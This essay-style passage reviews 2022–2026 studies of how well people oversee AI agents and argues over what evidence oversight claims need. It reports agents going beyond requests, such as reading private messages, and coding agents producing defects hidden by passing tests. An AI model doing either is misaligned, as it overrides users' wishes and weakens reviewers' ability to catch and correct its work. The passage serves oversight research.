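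Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Others saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven that went too far, and still approved 46.1 per cent of the seven. Even though the model caught every such action, protection still depended on how people responded. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome.

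Programmers did worse when nothing looked wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. Although they had read that the tests covered only basic functions, they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. For 79 per cent of those they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced Python programmers caught more than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference. The catch rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, which may be due to the feedback or just to practice.

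Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, mostly from one large company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect. That is a reasonable aim, but if the agent also used those tests to decide that it had finished, the developer is repeating the agent's check.

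Doctors did no better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

| Study | Reviewers and task | Planted problems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers who saw the consequences | 76% |
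| Yan | Non-developers who approved every action | 60% |
| Yan | Non-developers who saw what a model had flagged | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers checking for silent defects | 39% |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians checking AI-drafted messages | About 25–33% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the reviewers from this table. Most took place in simulations where missing a problem harmed nobody, and planted problems may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. But a vendor who assumes, without testing, that reviewers will catch 80 per cent of problems is assuming a higher rate than any of these groups achieved.

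### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that require it and found that they rely on people for oversight that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide. Because the policies treat this oversight as effective, they help governments justify using flawed and controversial algorithms. Suppose an agency wants to use a score that predicts which benefit claims are fraudulent, and critics object that the score is unreliable. The agency can reply that an official makes the final decision. Nobody then has to show that the score is accurate, or that the agency should be scoring claimants at all. If an official later follows a bad score, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

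Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency adopts it. Governments have largely kept to the older approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US rules for public-sector AI.

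Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of this but notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on people's biases. Laux also cites a finding that people initially trust an AI system more if they believe a human is in the loop, which suggests that this belief reassures people even if the oversight is ineffective. Laux would still keep human overseers, but would design institutions to limit how much trust is placed in them. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, share important decisions with others and answer for mistakes. Some of these measures also need testing. For example, sharing the job didn't help the students in Skitka's flight experiment.

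One could also object that Green's evidence concerns oversight as governments and researchers had arranged it so far. The volunteers who saw an action's consequences refused far more unsafe actions than those who saw an ordinary prompt, so a better design can help. Green can reply that a rule that only requires a human gives nobody a reason to build the better design. I think this is a sound criticism of rules that treat a human's presence as sufficient. It doesn't show that governments should stop requiring a human, because an agency willing to use a bad score with a reviewer might also use it without one.

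The two sides nearly agree on what to do next. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, but The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* objects that the Act assumes companies have designed their systems so that oversight will work. Requiring tests of that oversight would meet part of Green's demand without removing the human.

### The evidence a sound claim would give

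A vendor or employer who wants others to rely on an oversight claim could support it with five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the shop could report |
|---|---|
| Planted-error tests | How many harmful commands the developer stopped when testers mixed them in with real ones |
| Time per decision | How long she had, and how long she took, for each command that she couldn't undo |
| Information from outside the AI | Whether she had an order count from a query that the agent didn't write or run |
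| Real authority to refuse | What happened to the move, and to her, after each refusal |
| Results without the human | How many orders the agent loses on a copy of the database when a script approves everything |

Planted errors are the most direct evidence, and the shop can use them safely if the scaffold displays the harmful command but never runs it. Some should be errors that the agent's own check has missed, since only those show whether the developer misses the same errors as the agent. The test also needs enough errors to estimate her catch rate precisely. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent.

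A test can also overstate how well a reviewer normally catches errors, because the test itself can make them more alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the preceding task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a shop should spread its planted errors over weeks of ordinary work. Planting errors regularly might also keep the developer more alert, in which case the shop should continue it after the test.

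Time spent is easier to measure, but it is also easier to misinterpret. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. If the developer spends eight seconds on a deletion that depends on 300 earlier steps, she can't have checked much. But a long pause doesn't prove that she was checking. The programmers who caught silent defects spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed them, but they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing what they found.

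A formal right to refuse is weak evidence of authority, because a reviewer can be held responsible for the result and also penalised for every delay. The shop would have stronger evidence if it could show that the reviewer's earlier refusals changed what the agent did and that nobody penalised her for unnecessary ones. If she has never refused anything, the shop could have her refuse an action as a test to see whether the agent stops. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

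Comparing results with and without the human shows how much of the safety comes from her. Suppose the agent loses 20 orders in a set of trial moves when it works alone, and 19 when she supervises. The vendor can truthfully describe the job as supervised, but nearly all of whatever safety it has comes from the agent. If the agent instead loses only two orders when she supervises, the shop depends heavily on her and should worry about what happens when she is ill. Two agents with almost the same score can also need different amounts of human help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without people differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76 per cent of results reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.
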